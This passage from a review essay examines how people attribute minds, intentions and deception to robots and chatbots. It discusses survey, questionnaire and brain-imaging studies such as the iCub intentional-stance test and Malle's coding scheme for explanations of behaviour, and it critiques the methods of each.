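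What a robot says about its own mind may also affect how people judge its deception. In the largest study in the review, with 1,565 participants, people blamed a robot less when it justified its behaviour by citing its mental states, such as what it wanted. In Joo's experiments, by contrast, people who saw more of a mind in an AI tended to blame it more. Attributing a desire to an agent can reduce or increase blame, depending on what the agent is supposed to have wanted.

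### False answers from chatbots

Esposito and colleagues left language models out of their review because they think having a body changes how a machine deceives and how people perceive it. Chatbots also differ from the robots in these experiments, whose deception was planned by researchers. A chatbot may give a wrong answer that nobody planned, and users have no story that explains what it was trying to do.

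In a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues studied misleading answers from ChatGPT as "banal" deception, a term they took from the media scholar Simone Natale. They surveyed 220 people and interviewed 12. People most often reported oversimplified answers and outdated information. Whom they held responsible depended partly on their education and on how often they thought they had received misleading answers. Users became more cautious after getting such answers, but came to trust the technology more if they saw advantages in using it.

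These results show how people react to misleading answers, but they are weak evidence that people think ChatGPT means to deceive them. The researchers classed an outdated answer as deceptive, but a user might have called it a mistake. Survey respondents who are asked who is responsible for a deception also have to accept that there was one before they can answer.

People can also report only the misleading answers they noticed. Someone who believed an outdated answer and never checked it would not mention it, and would probably be less cautious than the users in the study. The players in the rigged whack-a-mole game could likewise report only what they noticed, but the researchers in that study knew which rounds the robot had fixed.

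Researchers could do the same with chatbots by planting errors and varying who gains from them. For example, a chatbot could give an old opening time for a museum, which benefits nobody, or wrongly say that a rival has stopped selling a product, which benefits the company that runs the chatbot. Judging by the cheating experiments, people would be more likely to see a purpose behind the second error, but like the readers who suspected Alex's host, they might attribute that purpose to the company.

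## How people explain robot behaviour in their own words

When people explain a robot's behaviour in their own words, as Nico's opponents did, any mental terms they use are their own, not the experimenter's. But it is hard to decide what each answer implies about the robot's mind, especially when the answer contains no mental terms.

### Malle's theory of explanation

The psychologist Bertram Malle developed a theory of how people explain human behaviour. In *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000), he turned it into rules for sorting explanations into four kinds.

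The first step is to decide whether the explainer, not the researcher, sees the behaviour as intentional. If not, the explanation just gives a cause. An example is "Anne was yawning because she hadn't gotten enough sleep", where it would make no sense to ask what she was yawning *for*.

People explain intentional behaviour in three ways:

- A reason is something the agent had in mind when deciding to act, as in "Anne watered the plants because she wanted them to thrive". The agent must have been at least dimly aware of it and have seen it as reasonable grounds for acting.
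- A causal history explains where the agent's reasons came from. If Jarron gives in during an argument "because he is good-natured", his good nature may have made him want to end the argument, but he did not think "I am good-natured, so I should give in".
- An enabling factor explains how the agent managed to do what it intended. Phoebe got all her work done because she drank a lot of coffee, but the coffee is not why she wanted to get it done.

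Knobe and Malle illustrate the difference between a reason and its causal history with the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason might be that he broke the window and so deserved punishment. She would not have thought that being a tyrant was grounds for punishing him, so if her tyrannical character led her to do it, that character belongs to the causal history.

Most reasons are beliefs, which can be true or false, or desires, which can be fulfilled. Malle has a third type for likings and dislikes, such as enjoying the music. People can state a belief or desire with a mental verb, as in "He started a diet because he thought he had gained too much weight", or without one, as in "I applauded because the show was good". Malle still counts "the show was good" as a belief, because it could be a reason to applaud only for someone who thought so.

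An explanation can use a mental verb such as "wanted" without giving a reason. If someone says Anne worried about her test results "because she wanted to do well", Malle treats her desire as a cause rather than a reason, because she did not choose to worry.

### One robot action, seven explanations

Suppose a delivery robot stops in a hospital corridor, and a visitor explains why. Under Malle's scheme, the explanation might fall into any of these categories:

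| The robot stopped... | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|
| because it thought someone was in the way | Belief reason, with a mental verb |
| because someone was in the way | Belief reason, without a mental verb |
| because it wanted to let a nurse pass | Desire reason, with a mental verb |
| to let a nurse pass | Desire reason, without a mental verb |
| because it was programmed to stop for people | Causal history |
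| because it has good brakes | Enabling factor |
| because its battery died | Plain cause |

All but the last of these classifications assume that the visitor sees the stop as intentional. Researchers can usually judge this easily when the agent is human, but when it is a robot, whether the visitor sees the stop as intentional is often what they are trying to find out.

The explanation that mentions programming can be meant in two ways. Malle classifies "Anne was very polite to the guests because she was taught to" as a causal history, since politeness can be deliberate even if someone's parents taught it. A visitor might likewise see programming as the source of the robot's aim of not hitting people. But another visitor might say the same thing to mean that the robot has no aims and that the program is a plain cause of what it does.

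"Because someone was in the way" is just as ambiguous. An automatic door opens because someone is in front of it, but hardly anyone thinks the door has a reason. Malle's test is to rephrase the explanation as "Someone was in the way, and that was its reason for choosing to stop". If the new sentence is acceptable, the explanation gives a reason. But people who disagree about whether robots choose anything will also disagree about whether it is acceptable.

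The same problem can arise with people. Suppose Anne applauds because everyone else is applauding. Malle counts the others' applause as her reason only if she was aware that she was applauding because of it. If she joined in automatically, he counts it as a cause but not a reason.

### Mental states without mental verbs

*People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019) used this framework to study how people explain robots' behaviour. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (Thellman and de Graaf) cites the study as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots' behaviour with the same folk-psychological tools they use for humans.

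Malle's distinctions help explain the word "subtly" in the title. A visitor who says that the robot stopped "to let a nurse pass" gives it a goal without mentioning a mind, and might deny that it has one. A researcher who searched the answers only for words such as "thinks" and "wants" would miss the implied goal.

Explanations of this kind are also weaker evidence than explanations with mental verbs, because researchers have to interpret them more. "It thought someone was in the way" explicitly attributes a belief to the robot, but "someone was in the way" attributes one only if the speaker sees the robot as acting for a reason.

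To compare explanations of humans and robots fairly, researchers also need behaviours that people find about equally surprising, intentional and desirable in both. Otherwise, a difference in the explanations might reflect the behaviour rather than the agent. Surprise alone does not seem to stop people from citing mental states, at least when they explain human behaviour. In the four studies in *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?* (Korman and Malle, 2016), people who explained puzzling actions in their own words overwhelmingly cited mental states.

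Self-driving cars are a useful test because they look nothing like people. Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, collected written explanations of what cars did in short video clips and had people evaluate them. The explanations often treated the car as an agent with goals and beliefs. People judged the explanations to be just as good, and to refer to a purpose just as much, whether the driver was a human or a computer.

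Participants answered in their own words, but the question could still influence their answers. One prompt invited explanations in terms of purpose, while another, which asked what would have happened otherwise, discouraged such explanations.

### A human and a robot in the kitchen

*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) compared how people judge the same behaviour in a human and a robot. Participants rated seven ready-made types of explanation instead of writing their own, so the study shows which explanations people accept but not which they would come up with.

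The participants were 90 university students in Sweden. Each saw eight pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, with a sentence describing each one. For 47 students Ellis was a woman, and for the other 43 a humanoid robot. Four behaviours were desirable and four undesirable:

- Ellis mops the floor, makes a fantastic cake, gets tipped by the dinner guests and is happy to be in the kitchen.
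- Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner, burns the cake, breaks a glass and is frustrated over cooking.

Students rated from 1 to 7 how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was. They then rated the plausibility of seven possible causes: a conscious goal, an action, the outcome of an action, an uncontrollable event, a temporary state, a disposition, or something about Ellis's surroundings.

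On average, the students rated the human's and the robot's behaviour as almost equally intentional (4.14 and 4.16). They thought the human had somewhat more control (4.61 against 4.08), and the gap was especially large for lying about the dinner and being happy. So people may see a robot's lie as less under its control than a human's, even though most of Kneer's readers were willing to say that a robot lied. Thellman and colleagues had no explanation for this result. The students may have thought someone had programmed the robot to lie.

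The average ratings for intention were similar, but students rated the desirable behaviours as more intentional when the human did them (5.40 against 5.00). The paper is inconsistent about the undesirable ones. According to the results section, three of the four seemed *less* intentional in the robot, but according to the discussion they seemed *more* intentional. The discussion is almost certainly right, because if the overall averages are the same and the human scored higher on the desirable half, the robot must have scored higher on the undesirable half, at about 3.3 against 2.9.

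Thellman and colleagues suggest that people see robots as more malevolent and less helpful than humans. Another possible explanation is that the students were less sure about the robot, or disagreed more about it. The robot's average ratings were closer than the human's to the midpoint of 4 for both good and bad behaviour, as we would expect if some students thought a robot does nothing intentionally and others thought it does everything on purpose. Ratings of the robot's desirable behaviours were also more spread out (a standard deviation of 2.12, against 1.66 for the human). In Petrovych and colleagues' study, ratings of a driverless car's undesirable behaviour were likewise nearer the middle than those for the human driver.

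### Which explanations fit the robot

Students rated seven explanations for each of eight behaviours, which gives 56 comparisons between human and robot, though the paper reports 58. Twelve comparisons showed a significant difference. If students judged the human and the robot alike, about three significant differences would be expected by chance, so some of the twelve are probably real, but most of the ratings were similar.

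Nine of the twelve differences concerned goals or dispositions. Students rated a goal as a more plausible explanation for the robot than for the human when Ellis burned the cake (2.3 against 1.4), broke a glass (2.5 against 1.6) or was frustrated (3.8 against 2.2). The robot's ratings were still below the midpoint, so students did not generally think it had burned the cake on purpose.

In five of the eight cases, the students found dispositions a better explanation for the human's behaviour than for the robot's. In Malle's terms, they were less willing to explain the robot's behaviour by a causal history such as Jarron's good nature. But the Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", so the students may have accepted that the robot had stable tendencies and been reluctant only to give it a personality.

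Thellman and colleagues also measured how much the students agreed with one another. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, ratings of intentionality scored 0.99 for the human and 0.97 for the robot, and ratings of control scored 0.97 for the human and 0.88 for the robot. They described all four scores as excellent and concluded that people have a shared folk psychology of humanoid robots.

This makes the agreement sound stronger than it was. The index measures how reliable the average of the whole group is, and averaging over more than forty people makes an average reliable even when individuals differ a lot. A standard formula converts the index for a group of *k* people, R, into the agreement we would expect between individuals:

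individual agreement = R ÷ (k − (k − 1) × R)

Individual agreement about what the robot could control was about 0.15 (0.88 ÷ (43 − 42 × 0.88)), compared with about 0.4 for the human. Individual agreement about intentionality was about 0.4 for the robot and 0.7 for the human. Students therefore agreed moderately about what the robot did intentionally but very little about what it could control.

### Explanations people expect from a household robot

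In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) went back to free-text answers to test whether a robot's looks affect how people explain its behaviour. Each of the 180 participants, all in the UK, saw one of three robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has one arm and a gripper, scores about 10 in a database that rates robots' human-likeness from 0 to 100. The small humanoid NAO scores 46, and Nadine, which looks like a real woman, scores 97.

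Participants read that the robot worked autonomously in someone's home. Each saw ten household actions, drawn at random from a list of 26, and wrote the explanation they expected the robot to give. This produced 1,800 explanations. Kopecka and Such classified an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, perceive, desire, feel or choose. A second researcher independently classified half of them, and the two sets of classifications largely matched.

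Most explanations were anthropomorphic for all three robots: 64 per cent for the Toyota robot, which looked least human, 72 per cent for NAO and 74 per cent for Nadine. The correlation between human-likeness and anthropomorphic explanations was significant but weak (0.176, p = 0.018).

How strongly this suggests that people attribute minds to robots depends on which explanations were counted as anthropomorphic. "It saw creases in the fabric" counted, and so did "The fridge was empty", on the grounds that the robot must have perceived the empty fridge. "To keep the plant healthy" counted as a desire. Explanations that mentioned sensors, scanning or programming did not count, although Malle's scheme could treat programming as the causal history of an intentional action.

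These rules can give odd results. One participant wrote that it was dark and the robot's sensors were triggered, which counted as non-anthropomorphic. If the participant had written only that it was dark, the explanation would apparently have counted as anthropomorphic, like the one about the fridge, even though people can leave out the mechanism without attributing a mind to the robot.

Participants mentioned technical ways of getting information less often when the robot looked more human (p = 0.036), but no single kind of anthropomorphic explanation became significantly more common. People may have seen more of a mind in the humanlike robot, Nadine, or they may just have thought less about sensors when looking at a human face. Kopecka and Such describe the study as exploratory, and they did not correct for the many tests they ran.

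Participants mentioned programming about equally often for all three robots. But the more human the robot looked, the less often they said it was following a request from its user (p = 0.035). Kopecka and Such suggest that people think of a machine-like robot as a tool to give orders to, and are more reluctant to treat a human-like one that way. They also suggest that people found Nadine unsettling and did not want to talk to it. Fourteen participants described Nadine with words such as "eerie", compared with three for each of the other robots.

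Only four explanations mentioned a feeling, for example that the robot was fed up with being inside, and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives. Kopecka and Such point out that people attribute thinking to robots more readily than feeling. The tasks probably also made mentions of feelings less likely, since few people would cite an emotion to explain why even a human was sorting the laundry.

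The participants were also writing on the robot's behalf. Someone who doesn't believe that a household robot notices anything might still expect it to report that it "noticed" a low fuel tank, because its makers would want it to sound natural.

### What a robot knows about the people around it

Most of these explanations concern a robot's beliefs or desires about things such as fridges and plants. A second-order belief is a belief about someone's mental state, for example that a person is trying to trick you. People who attribute second-order beliefs to a robot assume that it can work out what others are thinking.

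Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, tested for this assumption without relying on what people wrote. They showed 155 people a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, watching a ball being hidden under one of two cups. A person deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball while the robot was looking away. Participants then predicted whether the robot could find the ball.

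As in the false-belief task, a robot that knows only what it has seen should choose the wrong cup, but one that realises someone is trying to fool it could suspect a switch and choose the other cup. Nineteen per cent of participants predicted that the robot would find the ball, which Thellman and colleagues interpreted as implicitly attributing a second-order belief to it.

Participants could have made that prediction for other reasons. They might think the robot has a second camera or can hear the ball roll, or they might expect a lucky guess, which isn't unlikely with two cups. The 19 per cent may therefore include people who never thought about what the robot believed about the person.

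Participants then played a game in which a virtual version of the robot offered to divide resources with them. According to Thellman and de Graaf, those whose predictions had implicitly credited the robot with the second-order belief were less willing to accept unfair offers from it. Perhaps they saw an unfair offer as a deliberate slight because they thought the robot understood what people think. But participants chose their own predictions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

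Participants who had predicted that the robot would find the ball did not answer differently from the rest when asked directly about its ability to reason about other minds. Seeing the robot choose the right cup changed these answers but not how people played the game. Written explanations miss the silent attributions that Datteri describes, and in this experiment the attributions people expressed did not correlate with the ones their predictions implied.

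Thellman and de Graaf worry about what happens when such attributions are wrong. They argue that today's robots act mainly on information about their physical surroundings and have no working theory of mind. Someone who assumes that a robot can tell when it is being misled may expect too much of it.

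## Choosing between mental and mechanical descriptions of a robot

Researchers can avoid interpreting free explanations by asking people to choose between a mental and a mechanical description. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) did this with their questionnaire about the robot iCub in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* Many later studies use the questionnaire to measure how far people take the intentional stance.

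### How the questionnaire works

The questionnaire has 34 scenes, each made up of three photographs. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of a card game between iCub and a man. The man looks away, iCub leans towards his cards, and in the last photograph iCub is back in its original position. Participants see two sentences at opposite ends of a line:

- Mechanistic: "iCub was unbalanced for a moment"
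- Mentalistic: "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards"

Participants move a slider from the middle of the line towards the sentence they find more plausible. The mechanistic end counts as 0 and the mentalistic end as 100, so someone who moves the slider halfway from the middle to the cheating sentence scores 75. A participant's overall score is the average across all 34 scenes.

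Marchesi and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 106 Italian speakers, most of whom had no experience with robots. The average score was 40.7, which is on the mechanistic side. They found that it was significantly higher than 0, but nobody can score below 0, so the midpoint of 50 is a more useful comparison. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the average is clearly below the midpoint.

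### Strong answers behind a middling average

People's answers to individual scenes were often extreme, so the average of 41 does not show that they had only a mild preference for mechanistic descriptions. In 27 of the 34 scenes, the standard deviation was between 35 and 42 points. The maximum on this scale is about 50, which would mean that half the participants chose 0 and the other half chose 100.

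Average scores also varied widely between scenes, from 10 for the most mechanistic to 78 for the most mentalistic, and nine scenes scored above 50. Of the 89 participants unfamiliar with robots, 62 scored below 50 overall and 27 scored above it. But these two groups averaged 34 and 58, which are not extreme scores, so most people must have favoured a mental description for some scenes and a mechanical one for others.

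Marchesi and colleagues concluded that it made no difference whether iCub was alone or with someone. They based this on an analysis of which scenes people answered in similar ways, which does not test whether average scores differ. In the paper's data, the 13 scenes that include at least one person average about 50, and the other 21 average about 35.

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska revised the questionnaire in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (2021) and did find this division. They gave the original scenes to 353 French speakers and dropped two that participants had called confusing. They then used factor analysis, which groups items that people answer in similar ways, to reduce the rest to twelve. Scenes of iCub interacting with a person formed one group, with an average score of 51, and scenes of iCub alone formed the other, with an average of 31. A second sample of 135 people gave similar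 results (49 and 28).

The revised test is much shorter and gives two scores instead of one, but it keeps the slider and the paired sentences. Spatola and colleagues suggest that people find interactions more complex and use mental states to simplify them. The sentences could also explain the gap, because the researchers can write about cheating or understanding what someone wants when a scene includes another person, and these may be better stories than anything they can write about a robot alone with objects.

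### What shifts the choice

*I Am Looking for Your Mind* (Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people choose differently between mental and mechanical descriptions after watching a robot behave like a human or like a machine. The 34 participants watched a real iCub apparently playing solitaire on a laptop and sometimes glancing at videos on another screen. In the human-like version, iCub reproduced head and eye movements recorded from a person, while in the machine-like version it repeated a single pattern of movements. After watching each version, participants completed half of the questionnaire while an eye tracker measured their pupils.

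The average score was almost the same after the human-like behaviour (43.4) as after the machine-like behaviour (43.8; p = 0.934). The researchers also classed each answer as either mental or mechanical and focused on the 21 participants who leaned clearly one way. These participants chose mental descriptions more often after watching the human-like robot (p < 0.001). The evidence that behaviour shifts the choice therefore depends on how the researchers analysed the answers. Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues suggest that the first version people watched may have influenced their answers after the second, which would hide a difference in the averages.

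Pupils widen with mental effort and with arousal. The nine participants who leaned towards mechanistic descriptions had wider pupils when their choice matched the behaviour they had just watched (p = 0.005). The researchers attribute this to the effort of taking that behaviour into account. But they had expected more effort when the robot's behaviour clashed with how a person usually sees robots, and machine-like behaviour does not clash with how these nine people see them. The twelve who leaned towards mental descriptions tended to have wider pupils whenever they chose one, but this was not significant (p = 0.083). With such small groups, the pupil measurements are at most a hint that the two kinds of people reach their answers differently.

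What people already think about robots may also affect which description they choose. Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues cite a study by Perez-Osorio and colleagues in which people who expected more of robots were more inclined to explain the robots' behaviour by mental states. If expectations do affect the choice, people might choose fewer mental descriptions once they learn how robots work.

Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues (2023), in *The role of prior exposure*, found the opposite. They gave Italian high-school students a 45-minute lecture on robots, followed by two films of an experiment in which iCub watches videos with a person. One film shows what the person saw, and the other shows an experimenter controlling the robot from a different room. Students completed half of the questionnaire before the lecture and half afterwards. Scores rose from about 35 to 42, both for the 78 students from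 scientific and technical schools and for the 56 from an art school.

Roselli and colleagues suggest that scores may have risen because people come to like things they have seen more of, or because students were thinking of the hidden operator. A student who assumes someone is controlling iCub can reasonably say it was trying to cheat, because the operator may have been. The researchers checked the second explanation by comparing scenes with and without a person in them, and scores rose in both. But students could imagine a hidden operator in any scene, so this does not rule the explanation out. It is also unclear whether the lecture caused the rise, because every student attended it and the scenes before and after were different.

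Some people choose mental descriptions more readily than others, regardless of the experimental conditions. Marchesi and colleagues found no link between this tendency and age, gender, education or scores on two tests of how well people read others' mental states, though nearly everyone did well on those tests. Spatola and colleagues found that people with more negative attitudes to robots chose mental descriptions less often. Brain activity at rest also partly predicts people's choices.

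The evidence on personality is confusing. In their introduction, Spatola and colleagues predict that people who enjoy demanding thinking will choose mental descriptions less often. They found the opposite, but in their discussion they present this result as what they had predicted. Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues suggest that participants who favoured mental descriptions may enjoy demanding thinking less. They also leave open whether the differences between people are lasting traits, specific attitudes to robots or the state someone is in on the day.

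### Judging one description at a time

A participant who moves the slider towards one description has to move it away from the other. Spatola and colleagues acknowledge that the two might not be opposites. Someone could think both that iCub lost its balance and that it was trying to see the cards.

In *Human vs Humanoid*, Marchesi, Spatola and colleagues (2021) timed participants as they accepted or rejected mental and mechanical descriptions of a human's and a humanoid robot's behaviour. Participants were more likely to use mental descriptions for the human and mechanical ones for the robot. They responded faster to mental than to mechanical descriptions of the human, but their response times did not differ for the robot. The researchers argue that, at an implicit level, people find both kinds of description about equally fitting for a humanoid robot.

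The average response times could also be similar because some people respond faster to mental descriptions of a robot and others to mechanical ones. Some evidence supports this, since participants with a strong tendency to see human qualities in non-human things accepted mental descriptions faster.

The result for the human may partly reflect how odd it is to describe a person mechanically. When Marchesi and colleagues tried a version of the questionnaire with a human in place of iCub, participants found the task very strange and said the person seemed robotic.

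### From a slider to a stance

Researchers who treat a high score as a sign of the intentional stance rely on three assumptions:

1. People who choose the mental description attribute that mental state to iCub.
2. People who choose the mechanical description do not attribute a mental state to it.
3. Attributing mental states to something is enough to take the intentional stance towards it.

Critics can question each of them.

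Participants may choose a description because it fits the photographs better, whatever they think of the robot. In the card game, "trying to cheat" explains why iCub leaned towards the cards just as the man looked away, but "unbalanced for a moment" does not. If people were choosing this way, we would expect scores to vary widely across scenes, as they did.

In the questionnaire's defence, everyone sees the same photographs and sentences, so how well a sentence fits a photograph cannot alone explain why some people consistently score higher than others. People's answers were consistent across scenes (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.83). Choosing the description that makes most sense of a scene is also close to Dennett's practical view of the stances, although he was mainly concerned with predicting behaviour and the questionnaire only asks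 people to describe what has already happened. This defence is strongest for comparisons between people or conditions. The average of 41 is much harder to interpret, because the researchers could have raised or lowered it by writing different sentences.

Some participants may choose the mental description because they do not understand the mechanical one. Before their study, Marchesi and colleagues had 14 people with philosophy degrees rate the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without telling them that the sentences were about a robot. The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The researchers identified 15 unclear sentences, 14 of them mechanistic, and rewrote them, but they do not report a second round of ratings.

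A follow-up analysis by Roselli and colleagues gives no support to the idea that people choose mental descriptions because they cannot follow the technical ones. Difficult wording should affect people with technical training least, yet the 37 students from purely technical courses scored higher than the art students (40 against 34 before the lecture), though this was a small group. If difficult wording did drive people away from the mechanical descriptions, it would raise scores, and the average score was still below 50.

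Datteri also objects that some of the mechanical descriptions may themselves be mental. In one scene, a girl points at a ball and iCub gives it to her. Participants choose between "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" and "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements". Datteri argues that a robot needs an internal representation that changes as the hand moves in order to track it, and that this is not far from having a mental state about the hand. People who choose "tracked" do at least seem to prefer not to say that iCub understood what the girl wanted. A low score therefore shows reluctance to use certain mental terms, but it does not show that people see no mental states in the robot.

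Datteri argues that the questionnaire leaves out half of the intentional stance, namely the assumption that the system will act rationally on its beliefs and desires.

Suppose two people think that a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery wants to recharge and believes its charger is in the kitchen. One assumes that the robot is rational and expects it to go to the kitchen. The other thinks that its beliefs and desires trigger fixed responses, and expects it to turn round once and stop. Both attribute the same mental states to it, but only the first takes the intentional stance. Datteri suggests that the second might be taking a "mentalistic design stance", in which a machine has beliefs and desires that work like parts of a mechanism. Datteri (2023) had also argued that people can take mentalistic stances other than the intentional stance towards artificial systems.

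People can expect a machine to behave in the best way for its purpose without attributing beliefs or desires to it, as with a thermostat. So researchers cannot infer either of these two parts of the intentional stance from the other.

Some of the mental descriptions do seem to assume rationality. Wanting to cheat explains why iCub leaned towards the cards only if we assume that iCub would choose a sensible way to see them. This argument is weaker for "iCub likes round objects", the mental description of a scene where iCub looks at a ball. Datteri could also answer that a fixed rule linking the desire to the movement would explain the leaning just as well. To find out whether participants assume rationality or a fixed rule, researchers would have to test what they expect iCub to do next.

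Dennett declined to define rationality, which also makes it hard to fault a questionnaire for not measuring it. Datteri accepts that researchers would need a precise definition, even a narrow one, and points to an experiment by Gergely and colleagues in which rationality just means taking the shortest available path. In the experiment, 12-month-old infants repeatedly saw a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to reach its destination. Once the obstacle was gone, they were more surprised when the ball took the same curved path than when it went straight.

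Researchers could adapt this task to robots, but by Datteri's own argument they would also need to measure mental-state attribution, because people can expect a robot to be efficient without thinking that it wants anything. Datteri recommends treating existing tools as measures of that attribution alone. This seems a sensible way to read the questionnaire, and researchers who only want to know which mental states people see in robots lose little by it.

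### A robot that describes itself in three ways

iCub has a face and a childlike body, so the questionnaire cannot separate the effect of a description from the effect of how the robot looks. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, built a platform for studying the effect of language on its own. It uses a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that looks nothing like a person, which moves around a virtual bookshop or a small house.

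A user types commands and questions, and a language model writes the robot's replies in one of three styles. When the user sends the robot to the wellness bookshelf, it might reply in any of these ways:

| Wording | Part of the robot's reply |
|---|---|
| Mentalistic | "I believe I know where I'm going" |
| Goal-based | "The goal of this movement is to navigate to the wellness location" |
| Mechanistic | "Publishing Twist", followed by a list of numbers for its movement |

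Pisaneschi and colleagues plan to show people a video of the robot, either alone or with one of the three kinds of reply, and compare the mental states that viewers attribute to it. If the video is the same each time, any difference can only come from the words. They also want to find out whether people believe what the robot says about itself or merely find it a convenient way of talking.

The paper's results are sample conversations with the robot, with no ratings or answers from participants, so the platform has not yet produced any data on what people think.

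These samples also suggest that the wording will need work before an experiment. Besides using mental terms, the mentalistic robot calls the bed a "cozy spot where I can rest and recharge" and often admits to being unsure where it is. People might see more of a mind in it because it sounds friendly or hesitant. Few people will understand the strings of movement commands in the mechanistic replies, and some of these replies also appear to be wrong. A Twist command sets a robot's speed, but the numbers in the reply about the bookshelf are the bookshelf's coordinates.

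The goal-based wording may be the hardest to interpret. Pisaneschi and colleagues intend it to encourage the design stance, but people told that the robot's goal is to reach the bookshelf might infer that it wants to get there, just as "to let a nurse pass" can imply a desire. Researchers could test this by blocking the robot's path in the video and asking people to predict what it will do. Those predictions would also help answer Datteri's question of whether people expect the robot to act rationally.

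## Brain activity when the opponent is a robot

Researchers who use brain imaging have to interpret brain activity rather than people's reasons for choosing one description of a robot over another. Much of the disagreement in this field is about what the activity means.

### What a scan measures

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds. Oxygen changes the magnetic properties of blood, and the scanner detects the change. It takes a separate reading for each small cube of brain, typically about three millimetres across. fMRI is a slow and indirect measure of neural activity because it tracks blood oxygen, and each reading combines the effects of a huge number of neurons.

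The signal from one cube means little by itself, so researchers compare it between two conditions, such as playing against a person and playing against a computer. They call the difference a contrast. If an image has 50,000 cubes and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 2,500 will seem to differ between the conditions even if there is no real difference. Researchers therefore set a much stricter threshold or test only a few regions.

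The mentalizing network is a set of brain regions that are regularly more active when people work out what someone else is thinking. Its core regions are the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, and the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the brain behind the forehead. Many researchers also include the precuneus, towards the back of the brain, and the temporal poles.

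Researchers often use stories to find the network in their participants. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, had people read 12 stories about a character with a false belief and 12 about things like a photograph that no longer matched the scene. Both kinds of story required readers to keep track of something out of date, but only the false-belief stories involved a mental state. Those stories produced more activity than the others in the temporoparietal junction on both sides, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus.

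### Opponents that all play alike

To win at rock-paper-scissors, players have to guess the opponent's next move, so they have good reason to consider what the opponent is thinking. Researchers can therefore use the game to study mentalizing without mentioning minds to the players.

Researchers tell participants that they are playing against different opponents, but the moves always come from a random sequence or a script. A real person and a real robot would differ in speed, skill and style, and any of these could affect the players' brain activity. Keeping the play the same rules out these causes, so *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”*, a review of this research, attributes the differences in brain activity to participants' beliefs about the opponent rather than to the opponent itself. These beliefs can include an impression of what the opponent looks like, since participants usually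 meet the opponents beforehand or see clips of them between rounds.

The method depends on people not noticing that their opponent has no strategy, and they seem to imagine one easily. In *Can Machines Think?* (Krach, Hegel and colleagues, 2008), a participant complained that one of the robots "always knows what I am playing", though its moves were random.

### From a computer to a human in four steps

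Krach and colleagues had 20 men play against four partners:

- a computer
- a robot made of Lego, with two arms that pressed buttons
- BARTHOC Jr., a robot with the face, arms and torso of a small child
- a man.

Participants played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both got 20 points if they both cooperated and nothing if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 20 points and the other player got 10. Defecting always earns more points than cooperating in the usual prisoner's dilemma, but here it never did, though it was the only way to finish ahead of the partner. The researchers told participants both to beat their partners and to build up a high score, so participants had to keep guessing what the partner would do.

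Participants defected about 60 per cent of the time, whoever they thought they were playing. But the more human-like the partner was, the more fun they reported and the more intelligence they attributed to it.

The scans showed a similar pattern. Krach and colleagues numbered the partners from 1 (computer) to 4 (human) and looked for brain regions where activity rose with the number. They found two, the right temporoparietal junction and part of the medial frontal cortex. They concluded that people implicitly ascribe mental states to humanoid robots, though less than to humans.

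However, a rising trend across four partners does not show that activity rises at every step. Suppose a region's signal is 0 for each of the three machines and 1 for the human. A straight line through those four values accounts for 60 per cent of the variation between them, so a test for a linear trend could easily be significant. Krach and colleagues tested for curved trends and found none, which is some evidence for a steady rise, but a study of 20 people could easily miss a curved trend. They did not report comparing either robot directly with the computer.

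The researchers compared each partner with a control task in which participants just pressed two buttons in turn. All four partners, including the computer, produced more activity around the right temporoparietal junction than the control task did. The active area covered 664 voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan) for the computer, 1,123 for the Lego robot, 1,206 for the child-like robot BARTHOC Jr. and 2,602 for the man. These figures measure how far the activity spread, not how strong it was. The area was similar for the two robots and more than twice as large for the man.

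### A response to the human only

Chaminade, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *How do we think machines think?*, scanned 18 men playing rock-paper-scissors and came to a different conclusion. The opponents were one of the experimenters, a small humanoid robot and a computer. The researchers told participants that the robot's artificial intelligence used the results of earlier games to try to win, and that the computer played at random. They encouraged participants to look for a strategy against the experimenter and the robot, but said no strategy would work against the computer. In fact, the wins and losses followed the same script for all three opponents.

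Playing the human rather than the random computer increased activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the right temporoparietal junction and several other regions. Playing the robot rather than the computer made no significant difference in any brain region at the same strict threshold. The researchers then tested only the regions that had been more active against the human than against the computer. Neither of the two regions associated with mentalizing was significantly more active for the robot than for the computer (p = 0.207 in the right temporoparietal junction and p = 0.105 in the medial prefrontal cortex).

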